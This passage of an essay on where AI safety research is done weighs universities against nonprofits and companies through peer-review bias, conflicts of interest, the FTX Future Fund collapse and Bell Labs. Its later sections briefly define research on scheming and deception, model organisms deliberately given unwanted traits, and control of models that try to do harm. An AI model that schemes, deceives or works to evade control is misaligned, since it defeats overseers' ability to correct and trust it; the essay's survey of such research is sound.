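A 30% chance therefore becomes 40% for a paper from a top university and 47% for one from a top company.

Reviewers chose which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see the institutions preferred papers from famous ones, so the two groups were not perfectly comparable. Companies are also especially strong in web search. Tomkins and colleagues compared famous institutions with all others, so their results can't show how a little-known nonprofit would do against an equally little-known university.

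An older experiment bears more directly on that question. In the late 1980s, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who either could or could not see the authors' identities. Authors from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who had written the paper.

An obscure institution may be a bigger handicap than a non-academic one. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under false names and invented, low-prestige institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight. This is less striking than it sounds, because reviewers often disagree about the same paper. A journal that rejects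 80% of submissions at random would reject at least eight out of nine papers 44% of the time.

Other evidence suggests that prestige matters. *The present and future of peer review* cites a study of medical conference abstracts in which reviewers, when they could see the authors' institutions, favoured prestigious academic ones in the United States and other English-speaking countries. The main machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which should help a new nonprofit, although a reviewer who has seen the preprint will know who wrote it. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on safety papers, or on officials choosing whose advice to follow.

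### Professors as the public face of the field

Safety nonprofits have long used the standing of better-known scientists. Leading AI researchers signed FLI's 2015 open letter, and many people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. A signature shows that a respected person takes the danger seriously, but not that they have checked the research behind the statement.

The International AI Safety Report goes further by reviewing the evidence. According to Intelligibberish, more than 30 countries support the report, and its leader is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Another author is Ben Garfinkel, who took over GovAI when it left Oxford. Governments therefore get work by people inside and outside universities under the name of one of the most respected academics in AI.

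The report also covers harms that concern many academics outside the safety community. It calls for better records of the damage done by deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and for experiments on manipulation by AI. *Studying People to Study AI* cites this to support its case for more research with human subjects. Bengio's authority comes mostly from his research on deep learning, and he kept it when he founded LawZero, a nonprofit, but a young researcher at a nonprofit has no such record to rely on.

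### When governments turned to nonprofits and company staff

Some safety researchers have entered government after working outside universities. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center before becoming head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Few professors could have matched his experience, which was directly relevant to testing advanced models.

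American officials also wanted help from nonprofits when setting up the original institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was responsible for it, was short of money and needed outside researchers. According to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), two people familiar with the matter said that RAND, a large nonprofit think tank, was in line for a grant. The House science committee objected in a letter to NIST. A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of research that had failed peer review. RAND's spokeswoman accused the committee of misrepresentation.

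This dispute is the clearest case of politicians using the lack of peer review against safety research from a nonprofit. A government agency was willing to work with the nonprofit anyway. RAND is much older and better known in Washington than most safety nonprofits, so the same criticism might have hurt a smaller group more.

Other political disputes were about the meaning of safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, contrasts a 2022 White House document that treated discrimination as a safety problem with a California bill aimed mainly at preventing mass casualties and severe financial damage. At Britain's AI summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. She was questioning which harms governments should put first, and a professor who proposed the same priorities as the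 summit's organisers would have faced the same question.

Concern about catastrophe has also spread among people who advise on national security. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of national security professionals, including retired senior officers and former officials. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. FLI, which has campaigned on these risks for years, supported the survey. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a sceptical official would want to know how the institute chose the respondents.

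### Conflicts of interest outside universities

Many safety nonprofits depend on one donor, Coefficient Giving, and some researchers have close personal ties to it. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser there, according to Transformer. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. It tests models from companies where its founder and several of its researchers used to work, and has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations linked to effective altruism.

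These ties don't show that anyone has distorted a result, and Transformer's sources said people generally handle them in good faith. Experience at an AI company may also improve METR's tests. But outsiders can't see how friendship affects a grant decision or a criticism of a former colleague, so they have some reason to discount a favourable judgement.

Transformer also has a conflict of interest, because Coefficient is its main funder. The article discloses this and criticises Coefficient's circle at some length, which counts in its favour. It might still have been harsher if Transformer had a different main funder, and much of the public evidence about these relationships comes from this one article.

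Company researchers have a more direct conflict of interest, since their employer earns money from the systems they study. Transformer also accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", meaning that they warn AI could be catastrophic and then use their companies' safety research to justify building it quickly. If that is right, even a sound safety paper can help a company win trust that the paper doesn't justify.

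### Conflicts of interest at universities

Universities also take money from AI companies. OpenAI helped pay for Britain's Alignment Project, which funds many academics, and NVIDIA has pledged computing power to British universities. Professors who study closed models depend on their developers for access. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' influence on academics with that of the tobacco industry.

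An author's affiliation reveals only some of these conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) sorts the affiliations on language-processing papers into industry and non-industry, with universities and nonprofits both in the second group. This identifies authors who work for a company, but a professor with a company grant and a nonprofit with a single donor both count as non-industry. Readers would also need to know who paid for the work and who supplied the models.

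A tenured professor can usually afford to lose a company's support because the university still pays the salary. The professor's students may lose their funding or computing, though, and have less power to object. An adviser can also put pressure on a student's choice of topic without any company funding. One student interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* had an adviser who mainly wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn" more socially important questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

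The same team suggests that journals and conferences require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. It also proposes that nonprofits act as neutral intermediaries that arrange for academics to use company data under independent ethical oversight. A nonprofit could do this well if it did not depend on the company for money or future access, but it would have to disclose its donors' interests too.

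## What the research gained by being outside universities

Researchers outside universities gave up some of the trust that comes with a professorship. Defenders of the arrangement think the researchers gained freedom and speed in return, and that AI safety needed both more than it needed trust.

### The case for working outside

Much of the argument for working outside universities is about the freedom to choose problems that conferences and tenure committees would not yet reward. Sandberg concluded from his years at FHI that subjects without an accepted method are often valuable. He also concluded that useful work on them can begin outside universities, even in loose networks that only later become organisations. FHI had taken on less important work to pay its bills, and a member worried online that private donors would see it as a reason not to give.

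In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Lukas argued that progress in such a young field often comes from one person or a small group in constant conversation. A nonprofit can employ that group, including people without degrees, for as long as its money lasts. Steven pointed out in the same thread that companies and governments, not academic groups, build rockets and the most precise telescope mirrors, because such projects need large engineering teams. Experiments on large AI models need engineers too, and company staff can study a model before its release. Simon was mainly concerned about time, because he thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years but people needed the answer in 10.

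People outside universities also have less reason to present safety research as something else. Steven suspected that if a university had a newly endowed chair in AGI safety, its professors would spend the money on whatever they were already doing and add "AGI safety" to their CVs. He preferred to fund specific projects, at universities or elsewhere, and also wanted to persuade more academics to work on the problem.

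### Where six lines of work began

If this argument is right, we should find that outside organisations started valuable work that universities could not have done at the time. The table covers six well-known lines of research, including some that universities started.

| Line of work | Where it began | Could a university have done it then? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Berkeley | Yes |
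| Learning from human preferences, with deep learning | OpenAI and DeepMind | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Universities and Google | Yes |
| Interpretability of neural circuits | Mainly OpenAI, then Anthropic | Yes, on small models |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Nonprofits and AI companies | Only on models it could access |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Mainly Anthropic | Yes, on small models |

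The Berkeley work dealt with machines that pursue the wrong goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person who knows what she wants and a robot that has to find out. Both score points according to the person's wishes. Earlier methods inferred a person's goals by watching her and assuming she acted as well as she could on her own. The team proved that she can sometimes score higher by teaching the robot.

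In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and the robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so on her own she would make two staples. If she did that here, the robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot assumes she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

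All four researchers worked at Berkeley. Their funders included the defence agency DARPA as well as FLI, and one had an NSF fellowship. They stated their concern about AI openly and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so they evidently didn't have to disguise the subject. But Stuart Russell was one of the four, and a student with a less eminent supervisor might have had to be more careful.

Later work built on the idea. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve such games, which let them tackle larger problems. The team included three of the original four researchers. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) considers partners who may have to do entirely different tasks to cooperate well.

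A year after the Berkeley paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a more practical method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. People chose the clip they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the program then trained itself to earn high scores. If two clips score R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

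e^(R₁) ÷ (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

A clip that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robotics tasks, although ordinary training had access to the true score. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

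Christiano and colleagues said the basic approach was not new and listed many earlier papers. W. Bradley Knox had written a doctoral thesis on a related method at the University of Texas in 2012. Their contribution was to make the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, so one run on each of their seven games would have cost about $430. The whole project needed many more runs and several skilled researchers, but a university group could have paid for it.

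Academics soon took up the method. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) included it in a survey, and *B-Pref* (2021) provided a standard test for such methods. AI companies later used the method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT.

Adversarial robustness means that a model still works when someone alters its input to fool it. University researchers were studying attacks on spam filters by the early 2000s. In 2013 a team from Google, New York University, Montreal and elsewhere found that barely visible changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it, and groups at Berkeley and MIT later developed widely used attacks and defences. Research on adversarial robustness had data sets and scores, and it was the largest safety subject at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2020 to 2022.

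Steven's best example of outside work is interpretability research on neural circuits, the small groups of connected units that carry out a particular step inside a network. Chris Olah and his collaborators did much of it at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Much of the early work was on image classifiers that a university could have run, so the companies' main advantage was probably that they let a team spend years describing what it found inside a model without having to beat a benchmark. Many universities have since taken up interpretability, much as the Future of Humanity Institute hoped to start new subjects and hand them over to others.

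Organizations outside universities had a clearer advantage in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm or do so by itself. METR, an offshoot of the Alignment Research Center, is one of the best-known groups in this field. A university could test any model that was open or on sale, but it needed the developer's permission to test one before release. Academics have since joined this work. According to Longterm Wiki, the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, supported a University of Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents.

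A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted trait to study how the trait arises and whether further training removes it. Researchers at Anthropic argued for this work in 2023. University researchers can do it with a small open model, but they need a company's help to use its largest models.

These six lines of work suggest that outside organisations were seldom the only ones able to do the research, and were more often the first to want to do it or to pay a team to work on it full time. The six are not a random sample, though, and one of them owes a lot to both universities and outside organisations.

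### Subjects that conferences barely cover

Some safety subjects are still almost absent from the main academic venues. They are among the 17 subjects in the July 2026 classification of 2,328 conference papers on safety.

| Subject | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 |
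| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theories of how AI agents behave) | 27 |
| Control | 9 |
| Model organisms | 5 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

Control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. AI welfare research is about whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The last three rows add up to 16 papers, or 0.7% of the total, which supports the claim that outside organisations work on subjects that universities neglect.

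The counts also depend on where people publish. They leave out workshop papers, reports, blog posts and preprints that no conference accepted, and much of the work on control and model organisms appears in those forms. A philosopher who writes about AI welfare would normally publish in a philosophy journal. Control is also a new subject, which the nonprofit Redwood Research popularised only at the end of 2023.

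A language model put each paper under a single subject, so a study that builds a deceptive model organism may be counted under scheming rather than under model organisms. Nobody knows how many papers on these subjects the conferences rejected. If researchers submitted only a dozen papers on control, nine acceptances would be a very good result.

### Fashions, lost work and little-used theory

Critics object that people who escape academic fashion end up following the tastes of donors and companies. Dan Hendrycks made this complaint about interpretability, and Transformer reported in late 2025 that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. A nonprofit that had hired mainly for interpretability might find it hard to change direction if its donors pulled back too. But universities also follow money and fashion. Saphra and Wiegreffe list funders' need for grant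 recipients among the reasons academics became interested in interpretability.

Research done outside universities could be influential without appearing at a conference. Olah's teams published many of their results on circuits in an online journal and later on Anthropic's website, where anyone could read them. One objection is that much other outside work never reached anyone who could use it. MIRI and the AI companies kept some of their research private, so nobody outside can say how much was lost.

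The criticism is more serious for conceptual work, meaning attempts to understand advanced AI by reasoning without experiments. Steven thought MIRI and independent researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth were making more progress on some concrete problems than anyone in academia. The post's author feared that a field without any agreed approach would be building "castles in the air". The 2016 and 2017 papers on learning what people want offer a small test, because both teams cared about the problem MIRI had worked on for years. Both papers cite Bostrom's book, but neither cites anything by MIRI.

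Two reference lists are weak evidence, and ideas can spread without citations. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings helped persuade them to join the field. His influence seems to have come more from recruiting people and describing the problem than from technical results that others could build on. That work was still valuable while few academics were interested in the problem.

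Outside organisations may also get too much credit for speed. Fast Grants, a private programme, gave scientists money quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic without requiring them to leave their jobs. The writer Nadia Asparouhova notes that its founders were surprised by how many applicants came from top-ranked institutions. Faster grants to safety researchers who stayed at universities could have provided some of the speed that others gained by leaving.

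### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund made grants very quickly. It opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 grants worth about $20 million for work on AI. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars for grants they could propose. It typically approved these grants within 72 hours, while the National Science Foundation's target was six months.

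FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The collapse affected universities as well as nonprofits. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) calculated that the fund had announced more than $13 million for university-linked projects across all subjects, about a tenth of its total. Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the fund. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, but he couldn't, and he left on 1 February.

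People who had received their grants worried they would have to return them. American bankruptcy law can require the return of payments made in the 90 days before a company files for bankruptcy. FTX's new managers eventually recovered about $70 million, without going to court, from more than 50 nonprofits that worked on AI and many other causes. In October 2023 the managers were also seeking information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

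The Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.25 million from the fund, both survived. They had other support, unlike a nonprofit with a single donor. Kettnaker's case shows that a university doesn't necessarily protect people whose places depend on the missing money either.

### Bell Labs

Other sciences have also had important research organizations outside universities. In his reply to Simon, the 2022 post's author mentioned Claude Shannon as someone who had made a breakthrough in an academic way. But Shannon was working at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, when he published his mathematical theory of communication in the company's technical journal in 1948. Universities soon took up the subject, and Shannon moved to MIT in the 1950s.

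Bell Labs had several of the advantages that people claim for safety organisations. Its scientists did not have to teach or apply for grants, and they worked alongside engineers who could build what they designed. FHI borrowed a motto from Richard Hamming, a Bell Labs mathematician who liked to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them.

But other scientists could check Shannon's theorems immediately, while much early work on AI safety was harder to test. Bell Labs also had far more secure funding, because AT&T's near-monopoly on American telephone service gave it a steady income to spend on research for decades. Sandberg thought that long-term funding with few restrictions was more valuable to FHI than large sums, and few safety nonprofits have had anything comparable.
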